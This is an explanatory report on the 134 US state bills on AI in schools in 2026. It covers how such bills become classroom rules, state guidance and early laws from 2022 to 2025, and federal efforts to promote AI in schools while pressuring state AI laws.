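# US state bills on AI in schools in 2026

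## The 134 bills and how a state bill becomes a school rule

In 2026, legislators in most US states proposed laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in education. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 134 such bills in 31 states as of March, in an analysis published on April 9. The bills vary widely. California's AB 1159 would forbid the use of student data to train AI, Oklahoma's SB 1734 would let schools use AI only under an educator's supervision, and Georgia's SB 179 would make computer science, including AI, a high school graduation requirement. Most of the bills that MultiState describes deal mainly with K-12 schooling, but the count also covers higher education. Arizona's HB 4040, for instance, would require public universities as well as schools to adopt policies on students' use of AI.

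MultiState is a government relations firm in Arlington, Virginia. Its clients are Fortune 500 companies, trade associations and nonprofits, according to its job advertisement *Manager / Director, Strategic Government Relations*. Besides tracking bills, it retains hundreds of lobbyists a year for those clients and offers to help companies pursue their goals in technology policy. The best-known figure on this subject therefore comes from a firm that does more business when legislatures are busy. This helps explain why the count is so broad, but is no reason to think it is wrong. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, its general tally of AI bills, merges lists that the firm keeps for clients with very different interests, and includes study committees and budget items as well as regulation.

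The firm sorts the education bills into three areas: student data, limits on AI use, and AI lessons. The student data bills cover what technology companies may collect, how long they may keep it, and whether they may train AI on it. Vermont's HB 650, for example, would require educational technology providers to register every year and certify that they comply with privacy rules. Among the bills that limit use, Oklahoma's would bar AI from high-stakes decisions about students, such as grades or suspensions, and New York's A 9190 would keep AI out of classrooms below ninth grade, except for diagnostics and special education. The bills on AI lessons would add AI to the curriculum or to graduation requirements, often in the name of AI literacy, which means knowing how AI works, how to judge its output, and how to use it responsibly.

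Many bills belong in more than one area. MultiState files Idaho's SB 1227 under student data, but the bill also requires local AI policies, literacy standards, and teacher training, and forbids schools to replace human teachers with AI. A separate MultiState newsletter, *State AI Education Policy Balances Innovation with Student Protections*, has headings for governance frameworks, restrictions on students, and curriculum, but none for privacy.

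The total of 134 also depends on how bills are counted. Legislators often file companion bills, matching texts in both chambers, and a tracker (a list of bills that a firm or institute keeps under its own rules) may count each pair as two. MultiState's analysis names 13 bills but only 11 separate proposals, because Maryland and New Jersey each have a pair. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only AI in classroom instruction, listed 71 bills in 27 states in June. *States Put ‘Unprecedented’ Attention on AI’s Role in Schools* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, counted more than 50 bills in 21 states for the 2025 session. Interest clearly grew between the two years, but the three lists follow different rules, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

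### What AI does in schools

The bills deal with several kinds of software. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which use generative AI to produce text, images or other content on request. Students ask them to explain a problem or write an essay. Tutoring programs such as Khanmigo coach a student toward an answer. Teachers use AI to draft lessons and help with grading, and some schools have reading software that listens to a child read aloud and estimates fluency. Monitoring software scans what students write and view on school accounts and devices, often for signs of self-harm or violence. *Hand in Hand*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes this monitoring as ubiquitous.

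AI use is now common among both students and teachers. In the spring of 2026, 70% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used AI tools for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), which is based on interviews with 1,017 teenagers. In an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 K-12 teachers at about the same time, 62% said AI helped with their work. According to Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026), 54% used it at least weekly for planning or administration, but only 23% used it that often during lessons. Teachers' use may have leveled off for now. Langreo's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reported in November that Education Week's research center had found use holding steady over the past year.

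Much of the students' AI use probably happens outside school. Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) reports that just over half of the teachers in the NPR/Ipsos poll said students did not use AI in class. Teenagers who use AI for schoolwork mostly choose general products. Of these teenagers, 68% told Common Sense Media that they used multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, while 14% said they used AI tutors. This matters for the bills because a state can far more easily tell a district what software to buy, and on what terms, than govern a chatbot on a student's own phone.

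### Who governs American schools

The US Constitution does not mention education, so schools are mainly the states' responsibility. Each state's legislature passes education statutes and approves state funding for schools. Nearly every state also has a board of education, which turns statutes into regulations and sets academic standards. Its members are usually appointed by the governor or elected by voters. The state education agency, led by a commissioner or superintendent, distributes funds, checks that schools comply, and issues guidance, which is official advice that schools have no legal duty to follow. Roughly 13,000 local school districts run the schools, hire teachers and buy software. Elected school boards govern most districts.

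The federal government supplies about a tenth of school funding and can attach conditions to it, but federal law forbids its officials to direct what schools teach. So a requirement to teach about AI or adopt an AI policy usually has to come from a state or district.

Student data is the exception, because two federal privacy laws already apply to it. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) covers schools that take money from the US Department of Education. It gives parents the right to see their children's education records and to refuse many disclosures of them, and these rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college. A school may still share records without consent with a software company that works for it under its direct control. FERPA puts its duties on the school rather than the company. Its main penalty is the loss of federal funds, and parents cannot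 sue under it.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), by contrast, regulates companies. An online service that is aimed at children under 13, or that knows a user is under 13, must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, has allowed schools to consent in the parent's place when the company uses the information only for education. Nearly all high school students are too old for COPPA's protection, and much of the state legislation on student data is meant to fill gaps like this.

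### From filing to law

Suppose a state senator wants every district to have an AI policy and no school to suspend a student based only on an AI system's output. Once the senator files a bill with the senate, it is an introduced bill, and trackers will count it even if no other legislator supports it.

Senate leaders send the bill to the education committee, where in most states the chair decides whether it gets a hearing. Many bills never get one and die without a recorded vote. If the bill would cost money, a budget committee may also have to approve it. Committees often rewrite bills they like, so the version that reaches the full senate may require less of districts than the one the senator filed. If a majority of the senate votes for the bill, it goes to the house of representatives, which repeats the same stages with its own committees. If the house changes anything, the senate must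 accept the changes or negotiate a common text with the house.

The bill then goes to the governor, who may sign or veto it. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law in most states after a set number of days. The legislature can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote. A bill that becomes law in any of these ways counts as enacted. As of March, four of MultiState's 11 example proposals had not left their first chamber, four had passed one chamber, Georgia's and Mississippi's had passed both, and only Idaho's had become law.

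Many bills fail because time runs out. Most legislatures meet for a few months and adjourn in the spring, and four (Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas) held no regular session in 2026. According to the 2026 calendar that MultiState maintains for lobbyists, 33 of the other 46 had adjourned by the end of May. Bills face deadlines well before adjournment. In Oklahoma, legislators had to file bills by January 15, the session opened on February 2, and a bill that had not left its first chamber by March 26 usually could not advance that year. The session ended in mid-May. Florida required legislators to file all bills by opening day, January 13, and adjourned two months later.

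A March count therefore covers states at different points in their legislative calendars. Eleven legislatures had adjourned by the end of that month, so some of the 134 bills may have died before MultiState published its total. North Carolina's 2026 session did not begin until April 21. *AI in K-12 Education* (Ortiz, 2026), a policy brief for New Mexico's legislature, still cited 134 bills in 31 states at the end of May.

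Some bills in a 2026 count were introduced in 2025. Most legislatures work in two-year cycles that start in odd-numbered years, and about half of the states let bills that stalled in the first year carry over into the second. The firm MultiState counts 23 such states, although its own state-by-state table lists 25. In the other states, sponsors had to refile bills that failed in 2025. In Nebraska, 514 bills and resolutions carried over into 2026, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Worksheet One Hundred Ninth Legislature* (2026). In most states the cycle ended in 2026, so bills that did not pass by the end of the session have to start again in 2027. New Jersey and Virginia began their two-year cycles in 2026, so their unfinished bills can carry over into 2027.

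MultiState estimates that, on average, fewer than 15% of the bills state legislators introduce become law. AI bills have passed at about the same rate, with 99 of 635 becoming law in 2024 and 145 of 1,208 in 2025. At those rates, between 16 and 21 of the 134 education bills would become law, though both the 134 and the actual number of laws depend on whose list one uses. A single state's rate can differ widely from the average. Nebraska's legislators introduced 1,262 bills over the two years, and 361 of them, or 29%, became law.

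### From law to classroom

A bill usually doesn't change anything in schools as soon as the governor signs it. Steptoe's *Tracking Key Legislative Protocol Issues* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that most new state laws take effect 60 or 90 days after enactment or after the legislature adjourns, unless the text sets its own date. Education laws often set a distant date to give schools time to hire teachers and plan courses. Mississippi's SB 2294 would first apply its new course requirement to students entering ninth grade in 2029–2030, and Georgia's requirement would start in 2031–2032.

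How much happens next depends on how the legislature wrote the rule. Some bills state it in full. New York's A 9190 would set the grade below which classrooms could not use AI, and a school could comply without waiting for more detail. Others, like the imagined senator's, leave most of the work to the state education agency and the districts. The agency first has to write guidance or a model policy, and if the law calls for binding regulations, the state board must publish a draft, take public comment and vote. Each district then adopts its own policy, checks its software contracts against it and trains its staff. Maryland's companion bills, SB 720 and HB 1057, would set up an elaborate version of this process. The state department would issue guidance, local school systems would adopt policies, designated coordinators would oversee AI, and a university-supported process would certify that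 AI tools comply.

A rule can stall at any of these stages. An agency with no new staff may miss its deadline, or a district may copy the model policy and do nothing more. If a law only requires districts to have a policy, each district decides what to put in it, so neighboring districts can both comply and still treat the same homework assignment in opposite ways.

Surveys from the first half of 2026 suggest that much of the guidance on AI does not get from the district office to the classroom. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman, 2026), written for the polling company Gallup, found that 18% of public school teachers said administrators had given them formal guidance on using AI, 48% had only informal guidance, and 34% had none. Ipsos found that 33% of teachers knew of a formal school policy on students' use. Most of the year's new laws could not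 yet have taken effect, so these figures measure how well earlier advice and local rules had reached teachers. They also record only what teachers knew of, and a district may well have a policy that its teachers have never seen.

Students are no better informed. In Common Sense Media's survey, 35% of teenagers did not know or did not understand their school's rules on AI, and only 44% said a teacher had ever discussed in class when to use AI for schoolwork and when not to. Blocking AI tools did not always keep students from using them. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a block on an AI tool on a school network or device, and 59% of that group had switched to their own phone or laptop.

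## From voluntary guidance to the first state mandates, 2022 to 2025

School districts made rules on generative AI well before any state did. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within two weeks the Los Angeles school district had blocked it on school networks and devices. New York City, the country's largest district, did the same in January 2023, citing its effects on learning and doubts about its accuracy. The city's schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban in May and wrote that early fear had led people to overlook how the technology could help students and teachers.

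Oregon's education agency published the first known state guidance on AI in schools in August 2023, and California's followed in September, as Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues report in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026). That fall, the Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research center at Arizona State University, reviewed what every state was doing for *AI Is Already Disrupting Education, but Only 13 States Are Offering Guidance* (2023). Eleven of the 13 states in the title were still drafting their guidance, and another 21 had no plans to issue any soon.

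Some of the delay came from states' habit of leaving such matters to districts. Montana, Iowa, North Dakota and Wyoming all indicated to CRPE that local policy was enough. In Axios' *How states are guiding schools to think about AI* (2023), Bree Dusseault of CRPE also described state superintendents as "a little overwhelmed by AI" while they dealt with learning loss and students' mental health after the pandemic.

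Guidance then spread quickly. By April 2025, 27 states and Puerto Rico had published guidance, according to Mollenkamp (2025) in *States Agree About How Schools Should Use AI*. By the end of August 2026, 35 states and Puerto Rico had done so, including Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming.

### What the guidance contains

A typical guidance document defines AI, describes its benefits and risks, and advises schools on how to use it in the classroom. In early 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the nonprofit that also counts education bills, compared existing state guidance. Mollenkamp reports that CDT found broad agreement between Republican and Democratic states. Their agencies expected AI to tailor lessons to each student and relieve teachers of paperwork, but worried that it would threaten privacy, introduce bias and weaken critical thinking. They wanted people to oversee what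 AI produced and warned that software for detecting AI-written work was unreliable.

Memon and colleagues later coded all 36 documents, 1,539 pages in total, by topic. Data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias each appeared in 97% of them, and personalized learning and preparation for work in 86%. The researchers found almost no link between a state's choice of topics and its politics, wealth or student population, except that states with more Native American students were more likely to discuss tribal communities. With only 36 documents, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences. The percentages are based on the latest version of each document, and at least nine of those date from 2026, so they are a poor guide to what teachers could have read in 2024.

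The documents resemble each other partly because many states drew on the same source. TeachAI, a coalition that the education nonprofit Code.org helped launch, offers a toolkit with model wording for school AI policies. TeachAI's leader, Pat Yongpradit, told Mollenkamp that at least 20 states had used the toolkit. Memon and colleagues found that 28 of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, and that Wyoming's repeats parts of the toolkit word for word. Copying makes sense for a small agency with no AI specialist, but it makes agreement among 30 states weaker evidence than it looks, because those states did not reach their conclusions separately. The people most affected also had little part in the writing. Only five documents name students among their contributors, and none names parents.

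Critics have mostly complained about omissions. CDT argued in 2025 that, with some exceptions, states had neglected deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of a person) and had not explained how schools should involve their communities. Yongpradit disagreed, pointing out that some documents did cover community involvement and at least one covered deepfakes. Clarence Okoh, a lawyer at Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, objected that no state's guidance dealt with police use of surveillance technology in schools, such as facial recognition, and suspected that officials were thinking only of chatbots. Half of the documents now discuss deepfakes, mostly those that states released or updated in 2026.

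The guidance often gives school officials little help with buying software. Michigan, Montana and North Carolina do supply scoring sheets for comparing vendors, and Rhode Island advises districts to write a spending cap into AI contracts because prices change. But many states recommend checking products without assigning the job to anyone. The Learning Agency, an education consultancy, has proposed that states test AI products themselves and publish lists of recommended ones, much as Louisiana already does for instructional materials. Most states were far from being able to do so. *Evaluating AI in Education* (2026), an analysis by the education nonprofit Digital Promise, found that a majority were still at the exploratory stage in evaluating AI.

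### Why guidance binds no one

A state agency can usually make binding rules only where a statute gives it the power, and it must take public comment on them. Guidance does not require public comment, so an agency can publish it quickly and revise it often, which suits a technology that changes every few months. Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education* records that California's education department tells schools in its guidance that they are in no way required to follow it.

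Advice can still change what schools do. Administrators may follow it because they expect a rule later, or because they want something to point to if a parent complains. Voluntary standards sometimes become law. Memon and colleagues cite the US Justice Department, which wrote technical guidelines on web accessibility into its disability regulations. But guidance cannot guarantee a minimum in every district, and a state may not know whether anyone is using it. New Mexico's education department published its guidance in May 2025. A year later Ortiz, reporting to the state's legislators, could not tell whether schools were following it.

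A legislature that wants to go beyond advice can order districts to act, pay them to act, order the state agency to act, or prohibit something. By the end of 2025, states had tried all four.

### Tennessee orders districts to write policies

Tennessee's SB 1711 became law on March 11, 2024, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *2024 Legislative Report* (2024). It requires every local school board and charter school to adopt a policy on how students, teachers and staff may use AI for instruction and assignments. They had to have the policy in place for the 2024–25 school year. By July 1 each year, starting in 2024, they must send the policy to the state education department and explain how they will enforce it.

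The law sets almost no standards for the policy. Klein (2024) noted in *These State Lawmakers Want All School Districts to Craft AI Policies*, while the bill was still pending, that a district could welcome AI or forbid it. Public universities got an extra year. A university board that misses its deadline must explain itself to a legislative committee within 60 days, according to the text of *Tennessee SB 1711 (Use of AI Technology by Students)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The law has no such provision for school boards.

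School boards had less than four months between the law's enactment and their first report, and little help from the state. While legislators were considering the bill, K-12 Dive, a trade publication, reported that the education department had neither issued comprehensive AI guidance nor said it would. Several districts were still finishing their policies in mid-June, according to Tennessee Firefly's *AI policies are still a work in progress* (2024). Memon and colleagues still found no guidance from the department in August 2026. Tennessee required local policies without first offering districts a model, the reverse of the order in most states. Ohio took a similar approach in its 2025 budget law, HB 96, but also required the state to write a model policy.

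### Florida and Connecticut pay for tools

Two other 2024 laws offered money that districts could decline. Florida's HB 1361, which the House passed 113 to 0 and the governor approved on May 9, created grants for AI subscriptions and teacher training in grades 6 to 12. The legislature gave a center at the University of Florida $2 million a year to run the program, according to the Florida House's *House of Representatives Staff Final Bill Analysis*. That is less than two dollars a year for each public school student in those grades, so the program could reach only a small share of them.

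The Florida Legislature's *Committee Substitute for House Bill No. 1361* (2024) was unusually specific about software. A district that takes a grant must choose a platform that uses large language models "based on GPT-4, its equivalent, or a successor" and runs on a closed system. The platform must also tutor students one-on-one in line with the state's reading and mathematics standards, produce lesson plans, and let parents see their children's exchanges with the AI. Parental access is a safeguard, and later bills in other states proposed similar measures. Naming a commercial model in a statute is riskier. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, and the requirement is still current only because it allows equivalents and successors.

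Connecticut put its program into HB 5524, a large bill on state borrowing and spending. The law required the Connecticut State Department of Education to pilot AI tools and train participating teachers. The department announced a seven-district pilot on January 30, 2025, in *CSDE Launches Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence (AI) Pilot Program* (2025). According to the Education Commission of the States, an interstate body that advises on education policy, the pilot gave students in grades 7 to 12 access to state-approved tools.

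Each district received between $50,000 and $100,000 to work with one of five vendors, the Westport Journal reported. Thomas Scarice, the superintendent in Westport, told the local board that the state "does not give much time to consider all the variables" before a district had to pick its tool. Districts then had until June to try the tool and report back. A few months is probably too short to measure what students gain from a product, though it is long enough to learn whether teachers like it.

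Connecticut arranged for an outside evaluation, which the Florida program's rules for choosing a platform do not call for. Researchers led by Carolyn Lin of the University of Connecticut planned to survey students and teachers in all participating districts and hold focus groups in some. The State of Connecticut's *Understanding AI in Connecticut Schools and AI Pilot Program Evaluation* gives the end date as March 2026, by which time legislators around the country had filed most of the year's bills.

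### California and Illinois give the work to state officials

California's SB 1288, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, directs the state superintendent to convene a working group of teachers, students, administrators and others to examine how schools use AI. Some lists, including Ortiz's, put the law under 2025. The group had to produce guidance by the start of 2026 and a model policy for districts by the middle of that year, and it must report to the legislature by January 2027. The current version of California's guidance dates from January 2026. The law does not require districts to adopt the model policy.

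Illinois's first AI education law, in 2023, set up a task force on generative AI, which published its report in 2024. Its recommendations included more teacher training and more support for districts. In 2025 the legislature passed SB 1920, which requires the State Board of Education to write statewide guidance on AI. The board's document, dated June 2026, is 408 pages long, compared with two pages for Hawaii's, and is the longest of the 36 that Memon and colleagues collected. It came about three years after the first law and is advisory for districts.

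Both laws may well have given schools more to work with than Tennessee's did, though they look weaker. SB 1920 places no general duty on Illinois districts to adopt an AI policy, but a district that wants one can draw on hundreds of pages of guidance. Tennessee districts had to adopt a policy and at first had very little guidance to help them.

### Nevada prohibits a use

Nevada's AB 406, enacted in June 2025, restricts AI in mental health care, including in schools. According to Ortiz, public schools may not use AI to perform the functions of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker. Langreo, reporting on CDT's analysis, describes the law more broadly, as a ban on these employees using AI when they provide services to students. On Ortiz's reading, the law stops a school from replacing a counselor with a chatbot but does not stop the counselor from using AI for routine work such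 as drafting a letter, which the broader ban might prohibit.

The Nevada law is narrow, but unlike the other early statutes, it bans one use of AI in every public school, regardless of the local board's views. A school could comply with Tennessee's law by writing almost any policy, and could ignore Florida's grants altogether. Nevada legislators chose a use where the possible harm was easy to see. A chatbot that mishandles a conversation with a suicidal teenager can do far more harm than one that writes a poor lesson plan, and in 2025 several states were passing laws on AI in mental health for patients of all ages.

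### What legislators tried in the 2025 session

Nevada's ban was one of the few education proposals to succeed that year. The CDT analysis, by Maddy Dwyer, covered 53 bills in 21 states. Langreo gives the number in each of its five categories:

| Subject of the bill | Bills in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI literacy for students and training for teachers | 15 |
| Guidance on responsible use in classrooms | 13 |
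| Task forces to study AI in education | 12 |
| Bans on particular uses, such as mental health support | 8 |
| AI-generated intimate images made without consent | 5 |

Of the 53 bills, 25 called for guidance or a study of the subject. Only eight would have banned a particular use of AI in schools.

Four of the 53 bills passed, or about 8%, compared with 12% of all state AI bills that MultiState tracked that year. They were Illinois's SB 1920 and HB 3851, Nevada's AB 406, and a Louisiana measure to promote AI literacy. HB 3851 extended the definition of cyberbullying to cover AI-generated fakes, including sexual images of a student. It deals with how students treat each other rather than with the software a school buys.

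CDT's count of four laws affecting schools is probably too low. It leaves out Ohio's HB 96 and Arkansas's HB 1958, the latter of which requires public bodies, including school districts and charter schools, to adopt AI policies. Both are broader measures that cover more than schools, so a search for education bills could easily miss them. With those two added, local policy mandates would make up a third of the laws enacted that year, and the session would look less cautious than CDT's list suggests.

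Dwyer thought the bills lacked rules on what technology companies must disclose about their products. A district that wants to know what data trained a tutoring program, or how often it makes mistakes, has to ask the company, and a small district has little leverage. Older privacy laws help only in part. California's 2014 law, for instance, limits what a company may do with student data but does not require it to explain how its AI works. Ji Soo Song of the State Educational Technology Directors Association, which represents the state officials responsible for school technology, told Langreo that members kept asking how to vet AI products. The association has a guide to buying software, but Song acknowledged that AI may call for additional questions.

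### Why study came first, and what had changed by January 2026

In its review of 2025, MultiState says legislators encouraged research and held back from mandating AI use. One reason is that the technology changes quickly, which the firm says makes laws difficult to draft. A statute can take a year to pass and another to amend, by which time the products may have changed. Local control also mattered. Even Tennessee and Ohio, which did legislate, left most of the content to districts. A task force is also easy to vote for when teachers, parents and companies disagree, because it costs little and draws little opposition.

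In New Mexico, a short legislative session added to this caution. In 2025 the legislature asked for a working group, which met four times in June and July and then delivered its report. The group wanted enforceable privacy laws, mandatory district policies and a list of vetted tools, but it advised legislators to put off major proposals until 2027 because the 2026 session would last only 30 days. Legislators passed nothing on AI in schools in 2026.

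Legislators were also cautious about AI outside education. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which covers AI laws that affect private companies and excludes public education, found legislators moving away from broad frameworks toward narrower rules, often on disclosure. About 9% of the 210 bills it tracked in 2025 had passed.

By January 2026 the case for waiting was weaker. Task forces in Arkansas, Georgia and Illinois had reported, and their recommendations overlapped: AI literacy, teacher training, equal access, protection of student data and help for districts. Legislators who had wanted a study before acting now had one from their own state or another. More than half of teachers were also using AI in their teaching in some way, according to the Education Week survey data that Langreo cites. Lawsuits alleging that chatbots had encouraged young people to consider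 suicide had drawn legislators' attention to the risks for minors.

States also did not expect Washington to set limits for them. The Trump administration was promoting AI in schools, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to discourage state AI laws. Dwyer nonetheless told Langreo that states were going "full-steam ahead" and predicted more education bills in 2026.

The bills that followed were more numerous and had different aims. Ortiz found that the number of states with proposals to study AI in schools fell from eight in 2025 (including California, which passed its law in 2024) to four in the first five months of 2026. Over the same period, the number with proposals to require guidance or local policies rose from five to nine.

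## Federal support for AI in schools and federal pressure on state AI laws

While state legislators were drafting these bills, the Trump administration was encouraging schools to use AI and discouraging states from regulating it. It pursued both aims mainly through executive orders, which instruct federal agencies. These orders do not instruct school districts and cannot cancel state laws, so their effect on schools depends on how the agencies use grants, lawsuits and regulations.

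### The April 2025 order on AI education

President Trump signed the order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025) on April 23, 2025. It makes it national policy to promote AI literacy, train teachers in AI and introduce children to the subject early. The order created a White House task force, led by the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose members include the secretaries of education and labor. The task force had 90 days to plan a Presidential AI Challenge, a competition for students and educators. The order also directed agencies to enlist AI companies, universities and nonprofits in producing online materials on AI for K-12 students.

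The order included no new money for schools. Trump told agencies to steer existing grants toward AI where the law allowed it. The education secretary, Linda McMahon, had 90 days to explain how schools could use federal grants for AI, and 120 days to start favoring AI in grants for teacher training. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Education issued guidance confirming that schools can spend money from existing programs on AI if they meet the programs' other requirements. For example, a district could consider spending part of a federal tutoring grant on an AI tutor.

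### What the grant priority can make a district do

That same month McMahon proposed an AI priority for the department's discretionary grants, for which districts, universities and other applicants compete. The final version took effect on May 13, 2026. It does not affect most federal money for schools, which is distributed under formulas that Congress wrote, based on factors such as the number of children in poverty.

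According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), the department can apply its AI priority to a grant competition in three ways. If the priority is absolute, the department considers only applications that include AI. If it is a competitive preference, the department may give extra points to applications that include AI, or choose one of them over an equally good application that doesn't. If it is invitational, the department signals its interest in AI but gives those applications no advantage.

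A district that doesn't apply has no obligations under the priority. Applicants don't have to propose that young children use chatbots, since eligible projects include teacher training, high school AI courses and lessons on spotting AI-generated misinformation. If New York passed A 9190, which would keep AI out of most classrooms below ninth grade, its districts could still compete with projects like these, but they couldn't propose projects such as an AI tutor for every third grader.

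Many of the more than 300 parties that commented on the proposal wanted it to include safeguards, such as parental consent, cybersecurity standards and disclosure of how vendors use student data. The department declined to set federal requirements, arguing that safety and communication with families are "optimally decided at the state and local level." It also left families and educators to decide what use of AI is appropriate at each age. In *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, Bailey (2026) writes that the department may regret sidestepping parental consent, because opposition to AI and screens in schools is growing. The week Bailey wrote, New York City withdrew its plan for an AI-focused high school after sustained opposition from parents.

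The Education Department's answer could help states defend their laws. If a federal agency challenged a state's rule on parental permission, the state could reply that the department had left that decision to the state. That argument would not bind a court, but it would weaken any claim that schools need a single national rule.

### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

Outside education, the administration has argued for such a rule. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Senate Republicans softened the moratorium. Their final drafts would have put broadband funding at risk only in states that accepted a share of an extra $500 million, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The last revision also tried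 to exempt laws on children's online safety. Even so, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

Trump signed the order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gives federal agencies several ways to act before Congress passes one:

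- The attorney general had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. It also had to make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, as far as the law allows.
- Every agency was to consider withholding discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.
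- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs."

The order also directed two White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt (override) conflicting state laws. Under section 8, the draft must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

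Bullock points out that these exceptions, which seem to protect most school laws, apply only to the proposed bill. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Some conservative commentators expect agencies to leave such laws alone. Bullock doubts this could be a blanket policy, because "child safety" is vague and states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes to fit it.

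### The arguments for one national rule and for state authority

In the order, Trump mainly argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. He also contends that some state laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. In a letter reported by S&P Global, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, make the last point about New York's RAISE Act, a law on audits and transparency for large AI models. They argue that the act applies so broadly that New York becomes a "de facto national regulator."

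A small company that sells tutoring software could face different rules in every state. Bailey sees a similar problem in the federal grant priority, which leaves "age-appropriate" undefined and so creates "a fragmented landscape" for AI companies that want to sell to schools. But the school software market has never been uniform, because thousands of districts negotiate their own contracts. A federal law that overrode state statutes would leave those differences in place. A state standard may even make compliance simpler for a company if it replaces hundreds of local ones.

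Supporters of state authority object that Congress would remove protections without replacing them. Bullock argues that the order's primary goal is to eliminate state laws rather than to create federal policy. The gap would be wide for schools, because the federal proposals that followed in 2026 focused on the dangers of the most powerful models, and those dangers have little to do with whether software may decide a student's placement. States can also try different rules and compare the results. This is a good reason to let them differ on classroom AI, where nobody yet knows which rules work best, provided they pay for evaluations, as Connecticut did.

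### Grants, lawsuits and bills in 2026

The threat to states' broadband money remained unresolved throughout the 2026 session. Congress created the $42.45 billion broadband program in 2021, and about $21 billion remained after the administration cut the cost of building networks. States hoped to spend it on other needs. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the program, was supposed to explain by March 11 which states could be ineligible, but it postponed the guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that at the end of June the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised new guidance "this summer." In early September NTIA assigned some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service,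 but said further guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

Most legislatures therefore finished their sessions without knowing whether an AI law would cost them anything. Bullock had warned that the prospect of delay alone might deter some states, and thought Republican states were more likely to avoid a fight with the administration. Idaho, a largely rural Republican state, still enacted its school AI law, SB 1227, while the guidance was pending. Its legislators may have judged that a law about their own schools carried little risk.

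The FTC published its proposed policy statement in July, about four months after the order's deadline. The statement would treat a company as deceptive if it distorted its AI's outputs toward undisclosed aims (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC used Colorado's AI Act, an anti-discrimination law that Colorado has since revised, as its example of a state law that federal law may override. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), objected. EFF argued that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and EPIC argued that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law. Their arguments appear stronger than the FTC's. As Bullock notes, a policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself. A company could still cite it in court.

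In August the Justice Department sided with Elon Musk's company xAI in its lawsuit to overturn Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in a case between other parties. The case matters to schools because students have used this kind of software on classmates. But Minnesota's ban, like Colorado's act, is not a school law. It is aimed at the technology and does not tell schools what to do.

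Meanwhile, members of Congress were working on new bills. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models. Congress does not appear to have passed either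 proposal by early December 2026.

### Which school laws are most exposed

Congress can preempt state law explicitly, and courts can find that a federal law displaces a conflicting state law even if Congress did not say so. A federal agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it. Apart from the privacy rules in FERPA and COPPA, federal law contains little about classroom AI that a state law could conflict with.

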